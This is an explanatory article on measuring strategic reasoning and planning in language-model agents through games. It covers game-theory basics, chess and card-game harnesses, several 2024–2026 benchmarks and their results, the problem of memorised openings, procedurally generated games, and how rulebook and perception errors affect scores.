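# Measuring strategic reasoning and planning in language-model agents

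## What strategic reasoning is and how a language model plays a game

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions in view of how other agents will act and respond. For example, a chess player may decline to capture a pawn because doing so would expose the king, and a shopkeeper may hold a price because the shop across the road would match any cut. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) points out that their outcomes may be ones that none of the players intended.

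Researchers now put language models into these situations to measure how well they choose. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in text and writes a continuation. Many tests of language models consist of separate questions with fixed answers, but a game is a sequential decision task, in which each action changes the situation the player faces when choosing later ones. Usually an opponent changes it too.

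### From prompt to move

A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prints the text a model receives at each turn of a chess match on Kaggle Game Arena, Google's public platform for matches between models. The text gives the current position in a compact notation, lists every move so far and states which colour the model is playing. It ends with instructions to play the strongest legal move, reason step by step, and finish with the words "Final Answer" and the move.

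One of their examples is a late endgame in which Black has a king, a rook and a pawn, and White has only a king. The model receives the position as the string `8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54`. Slashes separate the rows of the board, digits count empty squares, lower-case letters stand for Black's pieces, and the single `b` means that Black is to move. Black can checkmate immediately by moving the rook to h5, which a model can find if it decodes the string correctly. If it misplaces a piece, it may propose an illegal move.

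The model writes its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and then its move. The harness checks the move against the rules. If the move is illegal, the harness reports this without explaining why, and a model that makes four illegal attempts in one turn loses the game. If the move is legal, the harness updates the board, the opponent plays, and the cycle repeats with the new position and a longer list of moves. A language model normally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend any information it needs about the earlier game.

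Chess prompts can leave out the rules because the models have seen them in training. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests models on newly generated card games, so its harness starts with a complete rulebook. Each turn, it adds what the player has been able to observe and a list of legal actions, and the model picks one. The chess harness doesn't list legal moves, and such design choices affect what a score measures.

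In some tests, the model must submit a whole plan at once. In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models set up complete forces for games such as tower defence, in which a defender places units on a field to stop attackers from crossing it. A simulator ran the battle and reported the result, and the model could then revise its plan for the next round.

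### The vocabulary of games

The *state* of a game is everything about the present situation that affects how the game can continue. An *observation* is the part of the state that a player can see. Chess players see the whole state, but in poker the state includes both players' cards and each player sees only their own. An *action* is a single choice that the rules allow, such as a raise. A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the player might face. Even a poor rule counts, such as "raise with a pair, otherwise fold." The *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a player, such as the chips won in poker, or one point for a win and half a point for a draw in chess.

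A game has *perfect information* if every player can see the whole state, as in chess, and *imperfect information* if something relevant is hidden. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes Dark Hex among its imperfect-information games. In Dark Hex, two players each try to connect their own sides of a board, and a player discovers an opposing stone only by trying to place one on the same cell. A game can involve chance and still have perfect information, as in backgammon, where players roll dice but both can see the whole board.

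In a *zero-sum* game such as poker, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a *general-sum* game, the gains and losses need not cancel. One example is the bargaining game that Plomecka and colleagues include, in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and both score zero if they reach no agreement. If one cares mostly about hats and the other about books, both can gain when the first takes the hats and the second takes the books. Team games can mix the two types. In a word-guessing game based on Codenames, two teams compete for one win while the partners within each team cooperate.

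A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest on average against a particular opponent. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then averages 1/2 − 1/4 = +0.25 a round, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each shape at random a third of the time, because every reply to such play earns 0 on average. Equilibrium play is safe, but it can miss points that another strategy would earn. Against the rock-lover it still averages 0, while playing paper would average a quarter of a point.

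### Planning, opponents and a small game tree

Planning means choosing an action by working out where it and later actions lead. It doesn't require an opponent; finding the way through a maze, for example, takes planning. A single round of rock-paper-scissors involves an opponent to think about but no later moves to plan. Chess involves both planning and reasoning about an opponent, because each player's plan has to account for the other's replies.

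For example, suppose a player is choosing between two moves. Move A wins material and looks worth +5. The opponent can reply with a mistake that leaves the value at +5, or with a better move that lowers it to −3. Move B looks worth +1, and no reply changes that.

| Move | Value as it looks after the move | After the weaker reply | After the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +5 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 |

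Look-ahead depth is how many moves ahead a player considers. It is counted in plies, and one ply is one move by one player. A player looking one ply ahead compares +5 for A with +1 for B and takes A. Looking two plies ahead, the same player compares −3 for A with +1 for B and takes B.

The second player follows the *minimax* rule. This player assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, and chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. If v(m, r) is the value of the position to the player after move m and reply r, the player selects the move with the largest value of min v(m, r), where the minimum is over all replies r. To look further ahead, the player repeats this step, taking the maximum on their own turns and the minimum on the opponent's.

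*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) applied the rule to a game far too large to search to the end, so a program has to stop somewhere and score the position it has reached with an approximate formula. The +5 in the table is such a score, taken one ply too early. Most programs for two-player games also skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move, a technique that the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes. In the table's example, a program that has already scored move B at +1 can drop move A as soon as it sees the −3, without examining A's other reply.

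Minimax chooses B over A because it makes the pessimistic assumption that the opponent will always find the strongest reply. If the opponent misses the strong reply to A with probability p, then A is worth 5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3 on average, which is more than B's +1 when p is above one half.

Opponent modelling means inferring how an opponent plays and using the inference to choose moves. Estimating p from the opponent's past play is one example. Another is noticing the rock-lover's habit after thirty rounds and switching to paper. Working out what another player believes is a related but separate task. *MindGames* (2026), a competition platform for language models, lists belief attribution under hidden information and opponent modelling as different demands.

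The simple rule also doesn't fit some games. It assumes that the opponent always chooses the reply worst for you, which can be false in general-sum games. A bargaining partner who played this way would refuse every offer, even though they would also get nothing. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player can't draw the game tree from a known position, because before any shared cards appear the opponent may hold any of 1,225 two-card combinations.

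### Choosing well without working it out

A player might also pick move B by recall, which means producing a move or solution it has met before. On the board, recall looks the same as calculation. It is most to be expected in chess openings. In matches that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran with models available in February 2026, all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, rated the games as roughly level early on, and the better models pulled away only in the middle of the game. In games with many attempts at illegal moves, only about 10 to 20 per cent of those attempts came early. The researchers partly attribute this to memorised openings, which is plausible, although positions also become harder to track as a game goes on.

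The same doubt applies to the small games in economics textbooks. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) compares earlier reports of high accuracy on classics such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with results on newly generated payoff tables. Before special training, the success rate for getting close to equilibrium was 2 per cent on unseen games with five to seven actions per player. Larger tables are harder as well as newer, so a lack of memorized answers cannot explain the whole gap, but good answers to famous games are weak evidence of reasoning.

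Reasoning traces also do not show whether a model calculates moves, judges positions at a glance, or relies on what it has absorbed from chess books. Google reported in February 2026, in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, that its Gemini 3 models' traces drew on familiar chess ideas such as piece mobility and king safety. A player would write about king safety in any of these three cases.

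### Why evaluators turned to games

A fixed set of questions no longer separates the best models once they all score near the maximum, and the questions may leak into training data, which is known as contamination. Evaluators also had people vote on which of two answers was better, which keeps the questions fresh, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that voters apply uneven standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. A game ends in a result that nobody has to judge. It also gets harder as the opponent gets stronger, as Google argued in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* when it launched Game Arena in August 2025.

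A language model may still rely on memory when it plays a game, since people have written a great deal about chess and poker. In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by choosing nine less-studied games, including Hive, Santorini, Pit and Arctic Scavengers. They excluded any game that they knew had a published strategy guide or an online forum about playing it better. GPT-4 had already learned the rules of the chosen games, and the researchers could not establish whether its training data also included strategy advice.

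GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from November 2023, played against each other, against a program that picked legal actions at random, and against a human. Each model played with and without a prompt to reason step by step. GPT-4 also played using Reasoning via Planning, a method in which the model predicts the positions its moves would lead to and searches among them, here to a depth of two.

No model matched the human overall. The human's rating was 1.76 (higher is better), compared with 0.16 for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, −0.50 for random play and −0.89 for plain GPT-4. These ratings imply that random play would beat plain GPT-4 in about 60 per cent of matches. The planning method scored −0.10, better than plain GPT-4 but worse than step-by-step prompting. Costarelli and colleagues suspect that mistakes in the first predicted position carried over into the next, so the model searched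 a tree that did not match the game.

Both ends of that scale are unreliable. The human was one of the benchmark's creators, who played only a small number of matches and did worse than random play at Santorini. The published table of average scores has no human result for four of the nine games. GPT-4's place at the bottom is largely due to a single game. The paper attributes it to Sea Battle, but the published scores show GPT-4 averaging 0.20 out of 1 in Sea Battle and losing every match of *Air, Land, and Sea*. Either way, one game can pull the overall rating below chance, so the rating is weak evidence of general strategic ability.

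Frontier models have since far surpassed this level. In 2026, five of them broke even against perfect play in card games that Shadarevian and colleagues had solved exactly.

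## Choosing games: what each kind demands and what models already know

Each kind of game tests some abilities and leaves out others, so the choice of game limits what a score can show. For example, breaking even at one family of card games doesn't show that a model can bargain, read a board or work with a partner. In famous games, a model may also score well by recalling what it learned in training rather than by reasoning.

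### Kinds of task

| Kind of task | Examples | What it can test | What it leaves out or mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Chess, checkers, Four in a Row | Look-ahead, keeping track of a position | Usually no hidden information; famous games also reward recall |
| Betting games | Poker, newly generated card games | Judging odds, bluffing, inferring hidden cards | Luck hides differences in skill unless players meet many times |
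| Bargaining | Dividing books, hats and basketballs | Finding a deal that suits both sides, inferring what the other wants | Little long-range planning; the partner affects the score |
| Team word games | Clue-giving games like Codenames | Word associations, predicting how a partner will read a clue | Little look-ahead; vocabulary matters as well as strategy |
| Hidden-role games | Werewolf | Lying, catching lies, persuading a group | One player's reasoning is hard to separate from the group's result |
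| Real-time strategy | Beyond All Reason, StarCraft II | Managing resources, armies and allies together | So many demands at once that a loss has no clear cause |
| Long single-player games | Exploration and management games | Keeping a plan going over hundreds of steps | No opponent who responds |
| Writing a program that plays | A program for a card game | Laying down a complete strategy in advance | Mixes in programming skill; the program may do the searching |

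A practical advantage of board games is that another program can often check the play. A chess engine can grade every move, and researchers have worked out the result of perfect play for some simpler games. Among the ten games on Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues list checkers as a draw and Four in a Row as a win for whoever moves first. A model that moves second in Four in a Row can therefore lose without making a mistake, so each model has to play both sides. But in chess and most other board games, players can see the full state of the game. Google added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 for this reason, arguing that people rarely make real decisions with complete information.

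Poker is expensive. A Game Arena match runs to 100 hands, and each side calls its model about 258 times, compared with about 42 times in a game of chess. At providers' prices, poker made up about $1.04 million of the platform's $1.44 million in model calls, although only 28 of the 39 models played it.

In bargaining and team games, a player's score also depends on a partner. Game Arena forms each team from copies of the same model. In its Coin Game, two teammates, each with a preferred coin colour, collect coins on a grid and can signal to each other only through their moves. A model may predict its partner's play because it would play the same way in its partner's position, so success doesn't show that it could coordinate with a person or a different model.

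In Werewolf, villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. Models play both roles, so the game tests both deception and the ability to detect it. But a villager may identify a werewolf correctly and still fail to convince the others, and a good talker may win the vote with poor reasoning.

Real-time strategy games combine most of these demands. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used Beyond All Reason, an open-source war game in which players gather resources, build factories and command large armies, and normally see only what is near their own forces. The game paused at fixed intervals, every minute in full matches, while the model decided what to do, so the test measured the quality of decisions and not reaction speed. In one-against-one matches, Gemini 3.7 Flash won all 30 games against the weakest built-in opponent and 30 per cent of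 games against the strongest. People using the same interface won all ten of their games at every level.

A player might lose such a match through a weak economy, poor scouting or badly timed attacks. The researchers therefore added five short games that each stress one demand, and asked people to rate what each game required. People rated every game highest on its intended demand, though every game also drew on other demands. The short games also showed differences that full matches had hidden. Gemini 3.7 Flash did at least as well as Grok 4.6 in every kind of full match. In the short games at middle difficulty, Grok won 83 per cent of those about meeting production targets, compared with Gemini's 67 per cent. Grok won only 13 per cent of those about defending several buildings at once, compared with Gemini's 60 per cent. With 30 games each, the first gap could easily be chance, but the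 second almost certainly isn't.

The labels on such games can mislead. In the game that Kim and colleagues label a test of opponent modelling, the player scouts a fortified base and picks an attack to suit its defences. This mostly tests whether the player can find out what is hidden on the map, and requires little inference about how an opponent plays.

A program that plays a game has to contain a complete strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write such programs for both players in 20 card games, then used them as opponents for other models. A program can also contain a search, in which case the computer looks ahead and the model only has to know how to set up the search. A strong program is good evidence that the model knows planning methods and can write code, but weaker evidence about the moves it would choose on its own.

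### Asking people what a game demands

The table above relies on common sense. Plomecka and colleagues tried to put numbers on such judgements for Game Arena, in a paper from November 2026. They defined six abilities, which raters scored for each game from 0 (absent) to 5 (defining):

- **Search and planning:** working out future turns, possible replies and long-term consequences before acting.
- **Tactical and constraint reasoning:** handling legal and forced moves, threats and traps whose effects appear within a turn or two.
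- **Spatial and topological reasoning:** understanding the layout of a board, including what is next to or connected to what.
- **Uncertainty and belief reasoning:** inferring what is hidden and revising the inference as evidence arrives.
- **Social and mental-state reasoning:** working out what other players believe, want and will do, which includes bluffing and cooperation.
- **Language and pragmatics:** understanding word meanings and what a speaker intends by a clue.

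Each scale had a description at both ends. For search and planning, 0 means a player can find a good move without considering what happens next, and 5 means whoever searches deeper wins. The raters were 15 AI researchers who specialised in games or played them as enthusiasts, and none was an author of the paper. They skipped games they did not know.

| Game | Planning | Tactical | Spatial | Belief | Social | Language | Raters | Agreement |
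|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Checkers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Lines of Action | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Dark Hex | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.34 |
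| Poker | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Bargaining | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Coin Game | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Word Association | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 9 | 0.67 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. The overall alpha was 0.745. Some of that agreement is easy to reach, since anyone who knows chess can see that it involves planning and no conversation. Agreement was much lower for Dark Hex and the Coin Game, which only three or four people rated.

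The raters also did not always follow the scale. A score of 0 for belief reasoning means that both players see everything. Lines of Action fits that description, yet its average score is 1.0. That could happen if one of the three raters gave it a 3 and the other two gave it a 0.

The abilities also overlap. Across the ten games, the average ratings for planning and tactical reasoning have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model that does well at the board games therefore gets credit for both abilities, and no game in the suite can be used to distinguish them.

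Plomecka and colleagues combine the ratings with match results to give each model an ability profile. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, but Opus 5 scored higher on planning, tactical and spatial reasoning and Sol on the other three. These profiles are useful for describing where each model wins, but they don't show how, because a model that played chess from memory would get the same credit for planning as one that calculated its moves.

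### Measuring demands by simulated play

Shadarevian and colleagues used simulation instead of raters for GENSTRAT, their benchmark of 50 two-player betting games. They released it in May 2026 and later revised it. Simple computer players, none of them language models, play each game many times, and the researchers calculate five properties from the results. The players include one that moves purely at random and a group of 100 fixed strategies, the better half of 200 that the researchers drew at random.

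- **State space** is the size of the game as a player sees it. The computer plays 3,000 random deals and counts the different situations that players meet, taking account of their cards, their chips and what they have observed. The score is a logarithm, so one extra point means ten times as many situations.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the comparison between actions now depends on what happens later in the game.
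- **Opponent dependence** is how much the gaps between the actions' payoffs change from one opponent to another, after averaging over the cards and the player's own later choices.
- **Private information** is how much a player gains from taking its own cards into account. Two players each simulate the rest of the deal before choosing. One uses its real hand and the other imagines a new hand for itself each time, and the score is the difference in their average winnings.
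- **Precision** is the cost of a near miss. For a bet, it is the payoff of the best amount minus the average payoff of the amounts next to it. For choices with no natural order, the comparison is with all the other options.

The calculation of temporal contingency takes five steps:

1. The simple players play the game, and the computer saves up to 90 decisions for each seat at which the player had a real choice.
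2. For each decision, the computer draws up 360 possible futures. They combine 4 ways in which the player might act later, 9 opponents and 10 arrangements of the cards the player can't see.
3. It tries every legal action in every future and records how many chips the player finishes ahead or behind. Three legal actions make 1,080 trials.
4. It splits the variation in these results into three parts. One comes from some actions being better on average, and another from some futures being better whatever the player does. The remainder, called the interaction, comes from the gap between actions changing from one future to another.
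5. It divides the interaction by the total variation, then averages over the decisions and the two seats.

As a formula, the score for one decision is V(interaction) / [V(actions) + V(futures) + V(interaction)], where V stands for variance. Suppose a player can bet or check, and there are only two possible futures:

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: bet | +4 | 0 | +2 |
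| Game A: check | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Game B: bet | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Game B: check | 0 | +2 | +1 |

In game A, betting is two chips better in both futures, so a player can bet without thinking about what comes next. The total variance is 5, of which the actions contribute 1, the futures 4 and the interaction 0, so the score is 0. Game B also has a total variance of 5, but the actions contribute 0, the futures 1 and the interaction 4, which gives a score of 0.8. A player in game B needs some idea of which future to expect.

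The score measures a little less than its name suggests. The futures differ in the cards that the player can't see, and those cards may already be in the opponent's hand. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a one-move game, a bet on a hidden coin toss, which gets the maximum score of 1 although there is nothing later in the game to plan for. A high score can therefore come from hidden information as well as from a need to look ahead.

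A smaller simulation with a new set of simple players produced temporal contingency scores that had a correlation of 0.92 with the original ones, so the method is repeatable. But the scores describe the games as weak players play them, and may not reflect traps that only a skilled opponent would set. The same limit applies to opponent dependence. Among these players, choosing the best action against a particular opponent gained almost nothing over choosing the best action against the whole group, but adapting to an opponent may help more when both players are good.

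Simulation also requires a game that simple programs can play. Programs that act at random can play a betting game, but they cannot hold a conversation in Werewolf or give a sensible clue, so evaluators still depend on human judgement for games played through language.

### How much of chess is memory

Ratings and simulations don't show what a model has already learned about a game in training. Contamination is less clear-cut in a game than in a set of fixed questions, because a model may have memorised an exact position, trained on many similar ones, or trained on general advice.

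Chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions by Shannon's estimate, and training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lists the huge number of positions among the features that make chess a demanding test, but real games keep returning to the same small set. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, simulated 50 games with strong moves and looked up each position in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The database contained most of the early positions. Coverage was lowest around move thirty and rose again late in the game, because published tables give perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces.

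The researchers then gave models 1,500 single positions and asked for the best move in each. The positions came in three sets of 500:

- **Familiar openings** each occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- **Scrambled openings** come from ten random legal moves by each side, and do not occur in the database.
- **Random boards** have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on squares picked at random.

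Stockfish measured how much worse each move was than the best one. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn, with a maximum loss of 1,000. An illegal move also counted as 1,000. The results for GPT-5, which the researchers tested in September and October 2025, were as follows:

| GPT-5 setting | Measure | Familiar openings | Scrambled openings | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
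| Minimal reasoning | Illegal moves | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| Minimal reasoning | Average loss | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Moderate reasoning | Illegal moves | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Moderate reasoning | Average loss | 9 | 70 | 287 |

With minimal reasoning, even GPT-5's legal moves on the random boards were no better than legal moves picked at random. Two newer models showed the same decline in March 2026, each at its lowest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of familiar openings and 52 per cent of random boards. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2 per cent and 72 per cent, respectively. A length limit cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers on the random boards; excluding those, its illegal-move rate was 54 per cent.

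Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. Anyone may find it harder to choose strong moves on an unfamiliar board, but the rules don't change, so a player who has learned them should not start breaking them.

The researchers report that placing pieces at random left the side to move in check on 54 per cent of the random boards, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar openings, which complicates the comparison. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most other moves are illegal. On one such board, White was in check and had a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved a knight, both ignoring the check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning got out of check, but chose a capture that gave up the chance to promote.

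Across all the random boards, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves on 22 per cent of boards with a check and about 1 per cent of boards without one, so its difficulty was mostly with check. For other models, check explains only part of the decline. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33 per cent in scrambled openings to 52 per cent on random boards even when there was no check.

Pleiss and colleagues also conclude that reasoning works mainly by amplifying what a model has memorised. Their evidence is that GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on random boards as on familiar openings but reduced its losses by a smaller proportion. These results do not support so strong a conclusion.

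On the random boards, which no model could have memorised, reasoning cut illegal moves from 65 to 12 per cent. The smaller proportional gain may reflect harder positions, because the three sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, and no human players attempted them for comparison. The study is good evidence that familiarity helps models a great deal when they answer quickly, but it doesn't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do on an unfamiliar board when they reason at length.

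Game Arena's Chess Openings variant partly addresses the problem of memorised openings. It makes games more varied by starting each one from one of the twenty most popular two-ply openings (one move by each player) on Lichess (*Confident at the moment of action*, 2026). But these positions are among the most studied in chess, so models can still play from memory for many moves.

### Generating new games

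A more thorough remedy is to use a game created after the model's training ended. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) takes a related approach with 20 unfamiliar games, some fixed and some reshuffled. Kim and colleagues have a team of language-model agents design, program and test new strategy scenarios from a plain-language request. Shadarevian and colleagues instead wrote a generator that assembles card games from ready-made parts, which lets them control the games' complexity directly.

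The parts include betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices, peeks at hidden cards and conditions that decide whether a phase takes place. A whole number called a seed fixes the random draws, so the same seed and settings always produce the same game. Each part has its own rule text, and the generator joins these texts into a rulebook.

Random assembly produces many bad games. The generator plays each one 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it for any of these defects:

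- The players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65 per cent of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40 per cent of the conditions are almost always true or almost always false.
- More than 20 per cent of the phases take place in fewer than 5 per cent of deals.
- The rules contain a branch that play can never reach.

Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. The move limit keeps the games short, so the benchmark can't test plans that span hundreds of steps.

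The researchers then picked 50 varied games from the 2,000. At each step they added the game farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, with distance based on six preliminary measures. These measures were not identical to the final five properties and took less computation. This method is designed to include unusual games, so an average over the 50 does not estimate how a model would do on a typical game from the generator.

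The game from seed 4643 uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. It proceeds as follows:

1. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three private cards.
2. Certain hands give a player a secret position. For example, Alice gets one if she has no clubs. A player with a position sees one of the opponent's cards.
3. In the first betting round, a player may bet any number of chips they have left.
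4. If both players still have more than 3 chips, each may peek at an opposing card, with a 50 per cent risk of paying a chip. Each then draws a card, the player with more chips gets another secret position and a further peek, and a second round of 1-chip bets follows.
5. If either player has a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and the combination moves chips between them. If Alice has a king, each player may then swap a random card with the other.
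6. The higher total wins the pot. Jacks count 11, queens 12 and kings 13, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3.

This game is at the 88th percentile of the 50 for temporal contingency, partly because the first bet can determine whether later phases happen. After the opening payment, each player has 7 chips. If Alice bets 4 and Bob calls, both have 3 left and the betting ends, so there are no extra cards and no second round. If she bets 3 instead, the game continues with the extra cards and the second round. To choose between the two amounts, she has to consider which later phases would help her.

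A careful player can also work out the opponent's hand from the size of the deck. The first deal leaves two of the eight cards, and the players draw them between betting rounds. Each player then has four cards and knows the opponent has the other four. Peeking just before the draw therefore risks a chip for information the player is about to get anyway. The second round still isn't simple, because a later swap could change who wins.

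A model can't have memorised a solution to a new game, because no strategy guide or record of earlier play existed for it to learn from. It can still use general knowledge of card games, such as when to bluff or how to estimate an opponent's hand. Shadarevian and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how models use general strategic knowledge in new situations. Such knowledge can also mislead a model. In ordinary poker, a pair of kings beats a pair of jacks, but under these rules two kings and a queen total 32, while two jacks and a 10 total 35.

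The rulebook for a new game may be wrong, and a model has no other source for the rules. Checks after the tournament found one serious software bug and several wording problems, including errors in 12 rulebooks about when a player pays a hidden cost. When the researchers reran matches with corrected rules and software, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

Once a new game's rulebook and match records are public, later models may train on them, so the evaluator has to draw new seeds.

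## Setting up play so that the score measures the model

A newly generated game rules out memorised solutions, but the score still depends on both the model and the harness. In late September 2026, Game Arena re-entered eight of its models under an updated harness. Plomecka and colleagues report that the eight gained between 21 and 101 Elo points over their ratings before the update. A 100-point lead on this scale means an expected score of about 64 per cent. The ratings of fifteen models whose set-up stayed the same moved by between −27 and +19 points as new opponents joined. Grok 4.3's gain of 21 is hard to tell from this ordinary drift, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained 101 and rose from 21st to 13th among the original 23 models.

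### The rulebook

A player can lose by planning badly or by misunderstanding the rules, and the result doesn't show which. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about pictures of positions in five tabletop games. The rulebooks range from 4 pages for Kingdomino to 44 for Pax Renaissance. Perception questions ask only what is in the picture, and rules questions ask the model to apply a rule to it. Puzzles ask for the best play over a short stretch, such as the most points a player can score by the end of the round.

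In Kingdomino, players build a kingdom out of tiles, and each connected area scores its number of squares times its number of crowns. In one simplified puzzle with four tiles to choose from, tile D extends a swamp to two squares with one crown, which adds 2 points. Tile C has a lake with a crown, but it would touch the kingdom's existing lake only at a corner. Corners don't connect areas, so tile C adds 1 point. A model that picks C may be able to compare moves and have only the corner rule wrong.

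| Questions | Average of nine models | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 63% | 97% |
| Rules | 36% | 89% |
| Puzzles | 8% | 82% |

The newest of the nine models were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these results are about a year old. They also overstate the gap between models and hobbyists on rules and puzzles, because the models' averages include runs without a rulebook, while the hobbyists always had one. Still, a model that misreads a third of simple scenes will fail many puzzles however well it plans. Models often did worse with images of the rulebook's pages than with the text alone, although the images included the diagrams and worked examples. Peper and colleagues found that models often copied the examples too closely.

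A low game score is therefore good evidence of poor planning only if the model can answer questions about the rules. Long rulebooks may also lower scores. In the card games of Shadarevian and colleagues, rulebooks ran from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters and were generally longer for games with more possible situations. Llama 3.3 70B did especially badly in these games, but accounting for rulebook length removed more than half of the extra deficit. Part of the model's apparent trouble with these games may thus be trouble with long instructions.

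The rulebook may also be wrong. Shadarevian and colleagues, together with eight language-model auditors, compared all 50 rulebooks with the software that ran the games and found problems in 34. Most of these rulebooks left out a detail, such as the auction winner's peek at a random card. According to 12 of the 34, the game settles hidden costs at the end, but the software deducts them immediately, so the opponent sees the smaller stack of chips and may infer that the player has paid for a secret action.

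Both players read the same text, so such an error favours neither seat, but it could favour a model that happens to guess what the software does. The researchers tested for this in several ways:

- They gave models the same situations with the original and the clarified wording. In the 12 games they tested, the change affected one model's bids in an auction and no other decisions.
- They replayed four games in full, two with a software bug and two with auctions. These are the reruns in which no model moved by more than one place, and the largest change in strength was 0.13 chips per game.
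- They replayed 542 matches across all 34 games with revised rulebooks. Models made the same decision as before 84 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 to 97 per cent when a model simply answers an identical prompt again.

These results make it unlikely that the errors distorted the ranking much, although the full replays covered only four games. In the larger replay, the result changed significantly for one of seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, possibly because the providers had altered the models since the tournament.

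The first audit found no fault in the software, but later automatic checks found a bug that affected about 1 per cent of matches. In one of these checks, a model from another family rebuilds each game from its rulebook alone, and a computer compares the rebuilt game with the original. To test this check, the researchers planted rule changes in ten games. It caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged none of the harmless ones. On the real games, most of its 82 alarms came from mistakes in the rebuilding, so people still had to judge each one.

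### What the model sees

Many video games show the player only a picture. If a model misreads it, even a good plan will fail. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, addressed this with a harness whose parts an evaluator can switch on and off. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after a preprint, *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025). The benchmark uses six games, including Tetris and Super Mario Bros. The harness has three modules:

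- **Perception** turns the screen into text. In grid games it reads the position directly from the game's software and lists objects with their coordinates, such as "Box at (2,3)".
- **Memory** supplies recent positions and moves, along with the model's own comments on what went wrong.
- **Reasoning** lets the model write a long reasoning trace before it chooses.

Without the harness, 40 per cent of runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play, compared with about 13 per cent with it.

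*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for models from spring 2025 on four of the games, two of which are shown in the table. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Candy Crush, the player swaps neighbouring sweets to line up matching ones, and the score is the number of sweets removed.

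| Model | Sokoban, no harness | Sokoban, harness | Candy Crush, no harness | Candy Crush, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 106 | 647 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 111 | 487 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 2.3 | 126 | 484 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 4.3 | 177 | 416 |
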